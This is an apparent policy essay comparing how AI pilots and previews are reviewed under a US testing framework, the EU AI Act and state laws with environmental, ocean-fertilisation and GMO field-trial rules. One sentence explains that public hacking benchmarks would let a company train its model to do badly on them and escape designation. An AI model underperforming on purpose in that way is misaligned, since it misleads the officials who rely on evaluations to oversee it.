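The agencies met their deadline, or nearly did. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not, and that the White House would not release the framework or say when companies would start using it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Later that month the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026).

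The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents anyway, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

The government has good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. If the hacking tasks were public, a company could train its model to do badly on them and escape the designation, and a foreign government could learn which abilities worry American officials. These reasons do not apply to the review procedure. Publishing how long a review takes, what a company must hand over or what happens after a bad result would not help anyone cheat on the tests, and the government has not classified the document that presumably covers these matters.

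The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the most detailed criticism. It objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It also objects that there are no published criteria for trusted partners, so nobody can assess whether an organisation should qualify.

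To address the first objection, the Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and the Lincoln Laboratory at MIT, act as third-party assessors. They have the secure facilities and the staff, they already work on AI and cybersecurity for the agencies concerned, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. Cleared officials would still make the final decision. The Federation accepts that this would take extra time and resources but thinks it manageable because the centres already have government contracts.

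These assessors would probably be good at finding technical errors in the benchmarks. They would be less independent of the government than of the companies, since the Defense Department sponsors such centres and the NSA is part of that department. This makes them a weak check on officials who might designate a model, or decline to, for political reasons. Their work would also have to fit into a window of 30 days at most, unless it starts while the developer is still training the model.

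The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners, based on an organisation's function and developed in consultation with the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency. These criteria would be particularly useful for pilots, because a bank or software company with early access to a strong hacking model can repair its systems before its competitors can. The choice of partners also determines what a trial can reveal, as the GPT-5.6 preview showed. Officials may sometimes need to refuse a firm because of intelligence they cannot disclose, and published minimum criteria would still allow that.

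Others think a voluntary scheme is too weak. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would be a target for attackers.

Defenders of voluntary rules have mainly defended a different document, the "super intelligence" accord that the president and six technology companies signed on 29 September. According to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*, the companies agreed to have internal controls over their models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor, and a board committee to oversee both. The accord is not legally binding and names no agency to supervise it. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* argues that this approach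 can adapt as the technology changes and avoids the pitfalls of government licensing. On this view, the accord still has some force because federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that broke a public promise.

That argument depends on the promise being public. It works for the accord, which anyone can read, but much less well for the testing framework, because competitors and customers can't complain that a company has broken a commitment they have never seen. Cato also finds the accord unclear about when and how the government may intervene, which the framework might have helped clarify.

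The accord does not settle how much review a pilot needs either. Its controls apply during training and deployment, without distinguishing a trial from a general release. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work but does not approve particular releases. After a meeting on 3 December 2026, the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and will aim for a first board committee review by the same date.

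### European rules for testing on real people

The EU's AI Act deals with trials more explicitly than either American rule. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and has since amended it. In the 2024 text, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on an AI system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. A company can therefore experiment in its laboratory without meeting the Act's requirements. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so a trial outside the laboratory needs another legal basis if the Act regulates that kind of system.

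Article 60 of the EU AI Act sets out a procedure for real-world trials of many high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps decide who gets welfare benefits. The company must submit a plan to a national authority describing the trial's aims and methods, where and for how long it will run, and which people it will cover. The authority must approve the plan, but if it does not answer within 30 days, approval is automatic unless national law provides otherwise. The company must also register the trial in an EU database. The trial may last six months, and the company can extend it by up to six more if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why.

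Under Article 61, participants must give informed consent before the trial starts, and they can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Law enforcement trials are exempt from the consent requirement where asking for consent would defeat the purpose of the test. Qualified people must oversee the system, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard its predictions and decisions. The company must report serious incidents and the final outcome to the authority, and it is liable for any damage.

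Like M-25-21, the European rule lets a trial begin before the system has met all the requirements for full use. But the European trial has a fixed maximum length, and an authority outside the company sees the plan first. The rule sets no maximum number of participants. Instead, the plan has to state the population, and the authority can reject a trial that is too big, which may be more workable than a single limit for every kind of system.

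Article 57 of the EU AI Act requires EU countries to provide regulatory sandboxes. A company in a sandbox that follows the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith will not be fined for breaches of the Act, though it remains liable for harm to others.

Neither route fits a limited preview of a general-purpose model very well, because Article 60 is for high-risk systems with a particular purpose. The question is then whether the preview counts as placing the model on the market, which the Act defines as making it available in the EU for the first time. Making a model available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and there is no minimum number of customers. The Act's introductory recitals mention API access as one way of placing a model on the market.

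A preview for 20 companies would therefore very probably count as placing the model on the EU market if even one of them received it there. The developer would then have to meet the duties for general-purpose models from the first day. For the most capable models, these include evaluating the model and reducing any large-scale risks it poses. Calling a free preview a test would probably not exempt it, because the definition covers models supplied for free and the research exclusion does not cover real-world testing. The developer could avoid these duties by choosing only partners outside the EU, but that would delay European firms' access without making the model any safer.

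### What counts as deployment in state law

California's law on advanced models, SB 53, requires a developer to publish a report on a new model before or when it deploys the model. Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

Giving a model to an outside testing organisation is clearly not deployment under this definition. A pilot is harder to classify, because the 20 firms in the example use the agent for their own work while the company learns from what happens. If the company calls this an evaluation, a regulator would have to decide which purpose was primary. Useful evidence would include whether the firms paid, whether they agreed to report anything, and whether the company set a question for the trial to answer. The GPT-5.6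 preview looks more like deployment because it had published prices, and OpenAI published its report on time.

The stakes are lower than in Europe, because a developer that publishes its report can release the model without anyone's approval. The law also covers some risks that arise before deployment, by requiring large developers to regularly send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

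The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a wider definition of deployment. It covered a developer's own use of a model as well as making the model available to others, with exceptions for training and evaluation, so internal use for ordinary work would have counted. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that legislators would amend it to bring it closer to California's law.

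Some US states, including Utah and Texas, have regulatory sandboxes, and Utah has used its sandbox for a trial of automated prescription renewals. These states mostly relax rules about the service, such as who may practise medicine. A company in a state sandbox could still be using a model that no government has examined.

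## How environmental law treats small trials

Environmental law had similar exemptions for small trials before the budget office exempted AI pilots. Since 1970 the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) has required federal agencies to conduct environmental reviews, and agencies have long excused small trials from most of this work. The EU also has a rule for short trials, and treaty bodies have spent nearly twenty years deciding which small experiments at sea a country may allow. Researchers also took the idea of impact assessments for algorithms from NEPA.

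### The steps of an American review

NEPA applies only when the federal government is involved. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, in a Supreme Court opinion reproduced in the law firm Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, describes the law as covering certain infrastructure projects that the government builds, funds or approves. A company that builds on its own land with its own money and needs no federal permit does not need a NEPA review, however large the project.

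For a major federal action, the agency first checks whether it belongs to a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally have no significant effect on the environment. A typical example is replacing the roof of a government office. The agency assesses the whole class in advance, so it only has to confirm that a particular project fits. Most reviews end here. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office reported an estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions.

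When no exclusion fits and the agency doesn't know whether a project's effects would be significant, it writes an environmental assessment, a fairly short study to answer that question. If they would not be, the agency issues a finding of no significant impact and the project can proceed. Agencies often reach this finding by adding measures that reduce the harm, such as keeping construction away from a river.

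If the effects would be significant, the agency must write a full environmental impact statement. The statement describes the effects and compares the project with alternatives, including doing nothing. The agency then publishes its decision with reasons. In 2023 Congress limited assessments to 75 pages and one year, and statements to two years and 150 pages, or 300 pages if the project is unusually complex.

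Under NEPA, an agency may approve a damaging project once it has studied and disclosed the damage, even if a less harmful option exists. In this respect NEPA is weaker than most AI developers' own policies, which provide for halting a deployment.

### The Energy Department's exclusion for pilots

The Department of Energy runs laboratories and pays for a lot of experimental equipment, so it has a categorical exclusion, numbered B3.6, for small-scale research, ordinary laboratory work and small pilot projects. The Department of Energy's *Categorical Exclusion Determinations* gives its limits:

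- The pilot should generally last less than two years.
- Any construction must be within or next to an area that people have already disturbed or developed, where utilities and roads are in use.
- The exclusion leaves out demonstration actions, meaning those large enough to show whether a technology would work at a bigger scale and suit commercial use.

The department's regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, sets no numerical threshold for "small". Officials judge the word in context, considering the project's actual size, what is normal in the industry, similar development nearby, and the expected emissions or waste. A pilot plant that would be small beside a refinery might be large beside a village. The budget office's AI memo gives agencies no such factors for judging whether a pilot is "limited".

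A project can fit the description and still need a review. On the form in the Department of Energy's *Renewal of Generic CX B3.6 Small-Scale Research* (2026), which concerns the Fermilab physics laboratory in Illinois, the official must confirm that the project belongs to the class, that there are no extraordinary circumstances, and that the project has not been split into segments. The department's examples of extraordinary circumstances include scientific controversy about a project's effects and effects that are uncertain or involve unknown risks.

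Every exclusion on the same list also requires that the project not threaten a breach of environmental or safety law, disturb existing contamination so that it escapes, or risk significant harm to sensitive places such as wetlands. If the project uses genetically engineered organisms, the operator must contain them in a way designed to prevent their release.

If AI rules copied this exclusion faithfully, it would be narrower than it first appears. It would not cover a new model whose abilities its developer does not yet understand, because the model's effects would clearly be uncertain. It would suit a well-understood model in a new setting, such as an old chatbot at a new help desk. The bar on demonstrations might also disqualify the trial with 20 firms, because the company is running it to decide whether to put the model on general sale.

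The two-year limit would matter much less for AI models, because their previews can be over within weeks and they are usually obsolete after two years of use.

The department also has exclusions that depend on hazard or containment. According to CE Explorer's *Microbiological and Biomedical Facilities*, an entry in a federal search tool, its exclusion for biology laboratories does not cover those at Biosafety Levels 3 and 4, which handle the most dangerous microbes. A tiny Level 4 laboratory therefore needs a review even though a much bigger ordinary one may not. According to CE Explorer's *Small-Scale Indoor Research and Development Projects Using Nanoscale Materials*, the exclusion for pilots with nanoscale materials covers only small indoor ones. An AI rule modeled on the biology exclusion would exclude a pilot from detailed review only if the model was below some level of dangerous capability,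 however many users it had.

### The European rule for short trials

The EU's Environmental Impact Assessment Directive sorts projects into two lists. Projects in Annex I, such as oil refineries and motorways, always need a full assessment. For projects in Annex II, the national authorities screen first and require an assessment only if significant effects are likely.

Point 13 of Annex II covers trials, meaning projects of the Annex I kinds that a developer undertakes only or mainly to develop and test new methods or products, and does not use for more than two years. Authorities therefore screen a trial refinery to decide whether it needs an assessment, instead of requiring one automatically. They can examine each project separately, apply thresholds, or combine the two. When they examine a project separately, they consider its size, its location, other projects nearby, and how probable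 and reversible its effects are. They must normally decide within 90 days and give reasons.

The US Energy Department has already decided that small pilots normally do no significant harm, and it looks for reasons why a particular one might. A European authority starts with no such presumption about a trial refinery, so it must examine the likely effects before exempting the developer from a full assessment, unless national thresholds already determine whether one is required.

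Size alone is not an acceptable threshold. In *Commission v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled against Irish thresholds for peat extraction and some other uses of land because they depended only on area. The court noted that even a small project can have significant effects if it is in a sensitive place.

### Splitting and connected actions

The Irish thresholds were also faulty because developers could keep each project below the limit while the projects together did serious damage. The court held that a country must not let developers avoid the directive by splitting up projects.

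American environmental law deals with small trials through the doctrine of connected actions. For decades, White House regulations required agencies to review actions together if one would automatically trigger another, if one could not go ahead without another, or if each was justified only as part of a larger plan. Courts often ask whether a part has "independent utility", meaning it would be worth doing by itself.

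In *Thomas v. Peterson* (1985), the US Forest Service had approved a road in an Idaho forest without studying the logging it was meant to serve. An appeals court required the Service to consider both together, since there was no reason to build the road without the timber sales and no way to carry out the sales without the road. In *Delaware Riverkeeper Network v. FERC* (2014), a company had upgraded one gas pipeline through four projects in quick succession. The energy regulator reviewed one of them separately from the others, and a court sent the case back.

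A real pilot usually passes the independent utility test because people learn something from it even if the wider project never happens, whereas half a road is useless. But the test works less well on a company that keeps adding groups of 20 firms. The company could say that each group is worthwhile by itself because it has paying customers. Its case would be better if it could also name what the second group would teach it that the first had not.

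The Energy Department's regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, says the department can cover a year of recurring activities in a single determination after considering their combined effects. An AI regulator could similarly require a company to declare all the pilots it planned for one model over a given period, and then judge their combined size.

### What changed in 2025

The Supreme Court narrowed what environmental reviews must cover in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. The Surface Transportation Board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin, mainly to carry crude oil, after a review of more than 3,600 pages. An appeals court found the review inadequate because it did not sufficiently analyze the extra drilling the railway would encourage or the later refining of the oil.

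The justices reversed this by 8 to 0 in May 2025, although three agreed only with the result. According to ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that judges owe agencies substantial deference, and that NEPA does not require an agency to study upstream and downstream projects that are separate in time and place. Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* adds that courts should leave an agency's choices alone if they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Even if a review is faulty, a court can leave the approval in force while the agency does more work, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* explains.

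Lawyers disagree about whether this is an improvement. Foley Hoag's *Supreme Court Holds That Agencies Have “Substantial” Discretion* warns that the ruling could weaken reviews as well as shorten them. The Cato Institute's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* welcomes it, arguing that some lower courts had turned a duty to study effects into a tool for defeating projects. Both could be right, since the same lawsuits delayed useful railways and exposed careless reviews.

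The ruling makes it easier for agencies to review a pilot on its own. Even if an agency can foresee that a successful trial will lead to something bigger, it no longer has to study a separate project just because that project is foreseeable. The railway was not an artificial fragment of a larger project, so the Court did not have to decide what happens when someone deliberately splits a project. The Fermilab form still had its segmentation box in January 2026.

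The White House also withdrew the regulations that its Council on Environmental Quality had issued since 1978, which applied across the federal government and included the definition of connected actions. On his first day back in office, President Trump ordered the council to propose rescinding them, and the withdrawal took effect in April 2025. Each agency now relies on the statute, court rulings and its own procedures.

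The Department of Energy's *DOE NEPA Implementing Procedures (June 2025)* cites the withdrawal and the *Seven County* ruling among the reasons for its new procedures. The department moved most of its rules out of the Code of Federal Regulations and into guidance, which is easier to change. *NEPA — Department of Energy* (2025), from Harvard's environmental and energy law programme, finds that the guidance limits public comment, makes draft impact statements optional and narrows the effects that officials must analyse.

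The Department of Energy kept its rules on small trials. Its *Notice of Interim Final Rule (2025)* (2025) lists the existing exclusions among the parts that stayed in the code, and B3.6 was still there in the copy that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026. The department's most routine actions, such as ordinary administration, used to be categorical exclusions, but under the interim rule in the Federal Register (2025) they now need no NEPA review at all. Pilots are still categorical exclusions, so an official still has to make the three checks.

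### Ocean fertilisation

American law excuses small trials partly because they are usually on land that somebody controls and an agency can inspect. Ocean fertilisation has neither advantage. Researchers add iron or another nutrient to seawater so that plankton grow and absorb carbon dioxide, some of which may sink with them when they die. This might slow climate change, but it might also use up oxygen in deep water, feed toxic algae, or take nutrients that plankton elsewhere would have used. When governments began writing rules, nobody knew at what scale these changes would become lasting.

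In 2008 the parties to the UN Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments to make sure that no ocean fertilisation took place until there was an adequate scientific basis and a global system of control. The Convention's *Biodiversity and climate change* (2008) makes an exception for small-scale scientific studies in coastal waters if they are justified by a need for specific data, thoroughly assessed beforehand, strictly controlled, and not used to sell carbon offsets or for any other commercial purpose.

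In 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity extended this approach to other climate geoengineering. The text in the Convention's *Climate-related Geoengineering and Biodiversity* again exempts small-scale studies that have had a thorough prior assessment, this time if they are conducted in a "controlled setting".

So a small experiment escapes the ban but still needs an assessment. This is nearly the reverse of a categorical exclusion, which exempts a small project from detailed study. Neither decision defines "small-scale", which soon led to a dispute. In early 2009 a German and Indian expedition spread iron over about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean. Campaigners objected that this was neither small nor coastal, and the German government suspended the experiment until it had obtained further reviews. An advisory group to UNESCO's oceanographic commission had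 already complained that the limit to coastal waters was arbitrary, because the most useful experiments take place in the open ocean, where plankton most often lack iron.

The parties to the London Convention and its Protocol, the treaties on dumping waste at sea, have an assessment framework from October 2010 that exempts no experiment for being small. IMO's *Assessment Framework*, a page from the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaties, confirms this and adds that countries may not set their own thresholds "at this time". Every experiment goes through the entire framework, although the amount of information needed varies.

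The London Convention/London Protocol's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010) on the Assessment Framework for Scientific Research Involving Ocean Fertilization* (2010) begins with an initial assessment of whether the proposal is really science. The researchers must explain what question they will answer and why they can't answer it another way, submit to peer review, and commit to publishing the results. Nobody may profit directly from the experiment.

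The environmental assessment then covers the site, where the added substances will go, what they will do there, how likely and serious any harm would be, and how the researchers will monitor and limit it. It also covers the cumulative effects of repeated experiments. Governments should seek consent from any country whose waters might be affected, approve the work only for a defined period and region, and publish the assessment when they make their decision.

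An official can end the assessment early if unacceptable harm looks likely, but must complete it before approving an experiment. This saves work on bad proposals without letting projects skip the full assessment because they look harmless. The framework also warns that widespread, prolonged low-level effects may add up to more than a brief, contained high-level effect, which a threshold based on the strength of each trial would not account for.

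I think the case against a threshold was fairly strong in these circumstances.

Nobody knew what limit would be safe, and ten countries could each have permitted one small trial in the same waters without any of them assessing the combined effects. The drawback was that a researcher who wanted to pour a few litres of iron solution into the sea had to answer the same questions as one with a shipload, though the answers were shorter.

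The framework has had limited legal force. A 2013 amendment to the Protocol would make a permit system binding, but it is not in force and has only nine ratifications, according to *Feeder Report 2026 Marine Geoengineering* (2026) from OSPAR, the body that protects the north-east Atlantic. Governments reaffirmed the biodiversity decisions in 2024, according to ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering. But when the parties asked countries what they had done to carry out the 2010 decision, very few replied (InforMEA, *Climate-related geoengineering*).

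### Impact assessments for algorithms

The idea of reviewing software comes partly from NEPA. In 2017 Andrew Selbst, an American law professor, proposed that police forces write impact statements, modelled on environmental ones, before adopting predictive software. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) set out a fuller scheme for public agencies. An agency would publish a list of the automated systems it used or planned to use, assess their effects on fairness and on the communities concerned, and let outside researchers examine them. The public could comment before the agency acquired a system and could challenge an inadequate assessment.

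Canada adopted a simpler version in 2019. Federal departments answer a questionnaire that assigns each automated decision system one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. The original directive covered only systems in production, not those in test environments. A pilot that decided real people's applications would presumably have counted as production, however small.

Selbst returned to the subject in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), when lawmakers were considering similar duties for private companies. He writes that such assessments have two purposes, to make developers think about harm early, while they can still change the design, and to produce records from which regulators can learn. He expects companies to weaken the first by fitting the duty into their existing compliance routines, but thinks the second can succeed anyway. If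 so, exempting even harmless pilots would deprive regulators of records from the period in which developers make many of their choices.

NEPA rarely applies to AI models. When a company releases a model with its own money, there is usually no federal action. The government's June 2026 decisions about who could use Mythos 5 come closer to federal action, since officials were approving something, but NEPA covers effects on the physical environment. In *Metropolitan Edison v. People Against Nuclear Energy* (1983), the Supreme Court held that regulators did not have to consider the psychological harm that restarting a reactor at Three Mile Island might cause neighbours. A court would be unlikely to treat hacking or unfair decisions as environmental effects. A data centre on federal land is different because it uses land, water and power like any other building.

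The method is also hard to transfer because an environmental review starts with a place. Biologists can survey a river before a dam goes up, draw a boundary around the area it might affect, and count the fish again afterwards. The London framework also needs a "region of potential impact". For the agent being tested, the 20 firms could serve as the site, and the company could record how many mistakes their staff made before the trial and compare that with later counts. But nobody can survey in advance all the outside computers that the agent might break into.

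A dam also stays much the same after its review, while developers keep changing their models. Agencies partly address this problem through programmatic review, in which they study a whole programme once and then write shorter reviews of the individual projects. Under the 2023 amendments, an agency can rely on such a study for five years before re-examining it, unless important new information appears sooner. Attaching the full review to the model would work similarly, but the review would have to expire much sooner.

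## Field trials of engineered microbes and crops

Unlike an industrial pilot plant, an engineered organism can breed, and wind and insects can carry it off the site. Since the 1980s, regulators in America and Europe have had to decide whether a small trial of such an organism needs less review than a large one. They have generally paid more attention to the type of organism than to the size of the trial, partly because some small trials have had large and expensive consequences.

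### The ice-minus bacteria

Some bacteria that live on leaves make a protein that helps ice crystals form, which increases frost damage to the plants. In the early 1980s Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos, of the University of California, Berkeley, altered such bacteria so that they no longer made the protein. The researchers hoped that this strain, which became known as ice-minus, would crowd out the ordinary bacteria when sprayed on crops.

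The two scientists needed approval from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because it funded genetic research at their university. In 1976 NIH had banned the release of any organism containing recombinant DNA (DNA that scientists have spliced together), and in 1978 it had allowed its director to make exceptions. The director approved two trials of engineered crops, but the researchers had practical problems and never planted them. Ice-minus would therefore be the first approved release to take place.

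The scientists applied in September 1982 to treat crops at six sites. Members of NIH's advisory committee worried about the number of sites, the lack of information and possible effects on rainfall, and voted only seven to five to recommend approval. The director postponed his decision. The scientists then submitted a modified plan for a single site, which the committee approved 19 to 0 and the director approved in June 1983. Environmental groups led by activist Jeremy Rifkin's Foundation on Economic Trends sued, and a judge stopped the trial in May 1984, a week before it was due to begin.

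### What the assessment left out

The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld that injunction in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985). The government conceded that the approval was a major federal action and that no categorical exclusion covered it, so NIH owed at least an environmental assessment. NIH and the university argued that the committee's discussion amounted to an environmental assessment, though it wasn't labeled as one.

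The judges disagreed because the committee had barely considered dispersal. NIH had warned in its 1976 impact statement that an escaped organism might find a niche, multiply and spread, and that ending the experiments would not stop it. The record of the ice-minus review had one sentence on dispersal, copied almost word for word from the scientists' application: insects or air currents might move some bacteria, but few living cells would travel and natural processes would limit their survival. The court objected that nobody had considered what those few cells might do. It also held that NIH could not simply call the effects unknown, because under the rules of the time great uncertainty was a reason for a fuller study.

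The university pointed out that similar bacteria occur in nature and that scientists had used chemically produced mutants without trouble. But it had claimed in its application that the engineered strain would be more stable and more competitive than those mutants. These traits were supposed to make ice-minus useful, but they also made it more likely to establish itself elsewhere.

Cutting the number of sites from six to one had reassured the committee, but it did not fill the gap the court found. Fewer sites give the bacteria fewer chances to escape, but a single escape can be enough if the bacteria can multiply.

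The court lifted the lower court's wider ban on releases and let NIH consider trials one at a time, provided that the agency reviewed each properly and considered whether it should also study the whole programme. Judge George MacKinnon agreed with the result but complained that the campaigners had ignored NIH's invitation to comment. He thought that an earlier objection would have produced a better record and perhaps avoided the lawsuit. He feared that such delays could cripple a promising science, and he understood why experts saw little risk in an organism so similar to ones already living in the fields.

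### The 1987 trials

By then Advanced Genetic Sciences, a small company in Oakland, had licensed the technology under the name Frostban. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates microbes used against pests as pesticides, announced permits for small field tests of two strains from which the company had deleted genetic material (EPA press release, 1985). Opponents sued again, but a federal judge ruled in March 1986 that the permits complied with pesticide law (*Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1986).

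The company had meanwhile damaged its own case. According to Modern Farmer's *The First GMO Field Tests* (2014), it had tested the bacteria without permission on trees on the roof of its headquarters, and the EPA fined it $13,000. The regulators' review of its plan did not prevent the company from starting early.

The authorised trial began on 24 April 1987 in Brentwood, California. The Los Angeles Times' *Public Fears Factored Into Gene-Altered Bacteria Tests* reports that a scientist in a protective suit sprayed 2,400 strawberry plants in less than 15 minutes, after more than four years of protests, lawsuits and delays. The state had insisted on the suit, which the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Testing the Future* describes as admittedly overdramatic. Vandals had uprooted most of the plants the night before the trial. Five days later, Lindow's group planted treated potatoes near Tulelake,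 on an acre surrounded by a 50-foot buffer, and vandals attacked that plot too.

The Los Angeles Times' *Plants Used in UC's Genetic Engineering Test Uprooted* reports that the Tulelake trial was meant to show how well the bacteria established themselves and how easily they moved to neighbouring plants. The scientists were therefore measuring much the same thing that NIH had failed to assess. This is the best argument for allowing a small trial before the evidence is complete, because nobody could fully measure dispersal in the open without releasing something. But the court had asked only for a serious evaluation of the risk, which officials could have based on greenhouse work and what biologists knew about the ordinary bacteria.

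A second Frostban test in December 1987 passed off quietly. The company never brought the product to market.

### Ten acres for chemicals, prior approval for microbes

The EPA normally requires an experimental use permit for testing an unregistered pesticide, or a registered one for a new use. Its rules, as the Code of Federal Regulations (2015) gives them, presume that some small tests need no permit. On land the limit is 10 acres, about four hectares, and on water it is one acre. Three other conditions apply:

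- The acreage is a cumulative total for each pest, so a company cannot run a series of ten-acre plots against the same beetle and count each one separately.
- Nobody conducting the test may expect to benefit from the pest control.
- The tester must destroy any food or feed crop involved, or feed it only to experimental animals, unless the government has already set a safe level for residues or waived the need for one.

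The EPA can still require a permit for a particular small test if it sees a reason to. The limit was still in use in 2026, when the EPA repeated it in its manual for pesticide companies.

This rule is much clearer than the "limited scale and duration" standard in the budget office's AI memo, and it deals with splitting directly. Its strictest part is the condition about benefit. Under an equivalent rule for AI, the trial of an agent with 20 firms would not be exempt, because the firms would be using the agent for their own work. Most other pilots would not be exempt either, because they go beyond experiments.

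A fixed acreage limit can also be too small for some trials. SFIREG, a group of state pesticide regulators, considered a complaint that researchers could not get realistic results on 10 acres for potato pesticides that farmers apply through large irrigation systems. The proposed remedy would also exempt 50-acre sites, up to 250 acres per state each year, for new uses of pesticides that the EPA had already registered.

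The 10-acre allowance does not apply to engineered microbes. A chemical becomes more dilute as it spreads, so the area sprayed is a rough guide to exposure, but a microbe may multiply. Since 1994, anyone who wants to release a microbial pesticide with deliberately altered genes has had to notify the EPA at least 90 days ahead, however small the plot. The tester must explain whether the microbe can survive and multiply outdoors, which insects might carry it, and how it competes with its parent strain. They must also describe how they will monitor the surrounding area and control the microbe if it turns up there. The judges in *Heckler* had wanted NIH to consider much of this.

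The EPA can then approve the test, require changes, demand a full permit or refuse. If it misses its 90-day deadline, the tester still has to wait, whereas under the EU's AI Act an authority's silence normally counts as approval.

The EPA exempts a test from notification if it takes place in a facility with adequate containment, such as a suitable greenhouse, or if developers have changed the microbe only by deleting or rearranging its own genes. Advanced Genetic Sciences made ice-minus by deletion, so a company could apparently now spray the same bacteria on a few acres without notifying the EPA first. It would still have to report any sign of serious harm within 30 days. The EPA can add exemptions by rule after public comment, so experience with one class of microbe can reduce review of later tests of that class.

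### Crop trials under the Agriculture Department

The main regulator for crops is the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). It has regulated certain engineered organisms since 1987 under laws against plant pests. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026) describes the two ways a developer can get authorisation for a trial. With a permit, APHIS sets conditions for that trial to keep the organism from spreading or establishing itself. With a notification, which is quicker, the developer states that an eligible plant will meet performance standards APHIS has already set.

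The notification standards specify the results a trial must achieve and leave the methods to the developer. A trial must not, for example, leave plants or offspring that could persist in the environment. Plants that make drugs or industrial chemicals are not eligible for notification. Trials that are eligible have no acreage limit. A developer who wants to sell the crop freely must petition for nonregulated status and show that it poses no plant pest risk.

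Neither route applies unless the organism is a "regulated article", usually meaning a plant pest or an organism that contains genetic material from one. Many older engineered crops met this test only because developers had used *Agrobacterium*, a bacterium that causes plant tumours, to insert the new genes. According to APHIS (2025), a plant with foreign genes but no pest DNA falls outside the rules if it isn't likely to be a pest itself. Its developer could plant a thousand acres without telling APHIS, but would need authorisation to plant half an acre of a similar plant made with *Agrobacterium*.

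In May 2020 APHIS replaced this system with the SECURE rule, which focused more on an organism's properties and less on how developers had made it. The rule abolished notifications and exempted many plants with changes that conventional breeding could also have produced. On 2 December 2024 a federal court in California annulled the rule, holding that APHIS had violated administrative procedure law. The court did not apply its decision retroactively, partly because APHIS had already exempted at least 99 plants, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *USDA Reverts to Pre-2020 Regulatory Framework for Genetically Engineered Organisms*.

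The older rules therefore came back. APHIS resumed permits in January 2025, notifications in February and petitions in March, according to its *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*. The rules were still in use in November 2026, when APHIS announced a new petition for an engineered corn (Bergeson 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

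The separate US rules for engineered organisms may not last. In May 2026 USDA asked the public whether it should regulate these organisms under its general rules on plant pests instead, arguing that decades of reviews had revealed no distinct set of risks. Weed scientists have reason to care, because they study what happens when a plant with a useful gene grows in the wrong field. The Weed Science Society of America's reply, *Request for information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), advised against the change until the officials who run the general rules have a transparent, science-based framework of comparable quality.

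### The European step-by-step principle

The EU requires more before a trial. Directive 2001/18, which governs the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, has separate procedures for trials (Part B) and marketing (Part C).

Before a field trial, the developer sends the national authority a technical file and an environmental risk assessment. The authority has 90 days to respond, though it can pause this period while it waits for more information or consults the public. The developer needs written consent before starting, whatever the size of the plot. One application can cover releases of the same organism at several sites if they serve the same purpose within a defined period. After the trial, the developer must report the results.

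Consent to a trial does not cover marketing, which needs a second consent. The national authority assesses the product, and the other EU countries and the European Commission can object. The second consent lasts at most ten years and includes a monitoring plan.

The directive's introductory recitals connect the two parts through a step-by-step principle. Developers should loosen containment and increase the scale gradually, taking each step only if the evaluation of the earlier ones shows that the next is acceptable. No organism should reach the market without satisfactory field testing in the ecosystems that its use could affect. This resembles the staged release of AI systems, except that a public authority decides whether the organism moves from trial to market. The review before a trial can reasonably be smaller than the one before marketing, because it only has to cover the effects of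 that trial.

Governments can also block products at each step for reasons that have little to do with the trials. Farmers in the EU grow only one engineered crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, and since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation on grounds such as land use or farm policy. Developers who expect to be refused commercial approval have little reason to pay for field trials.

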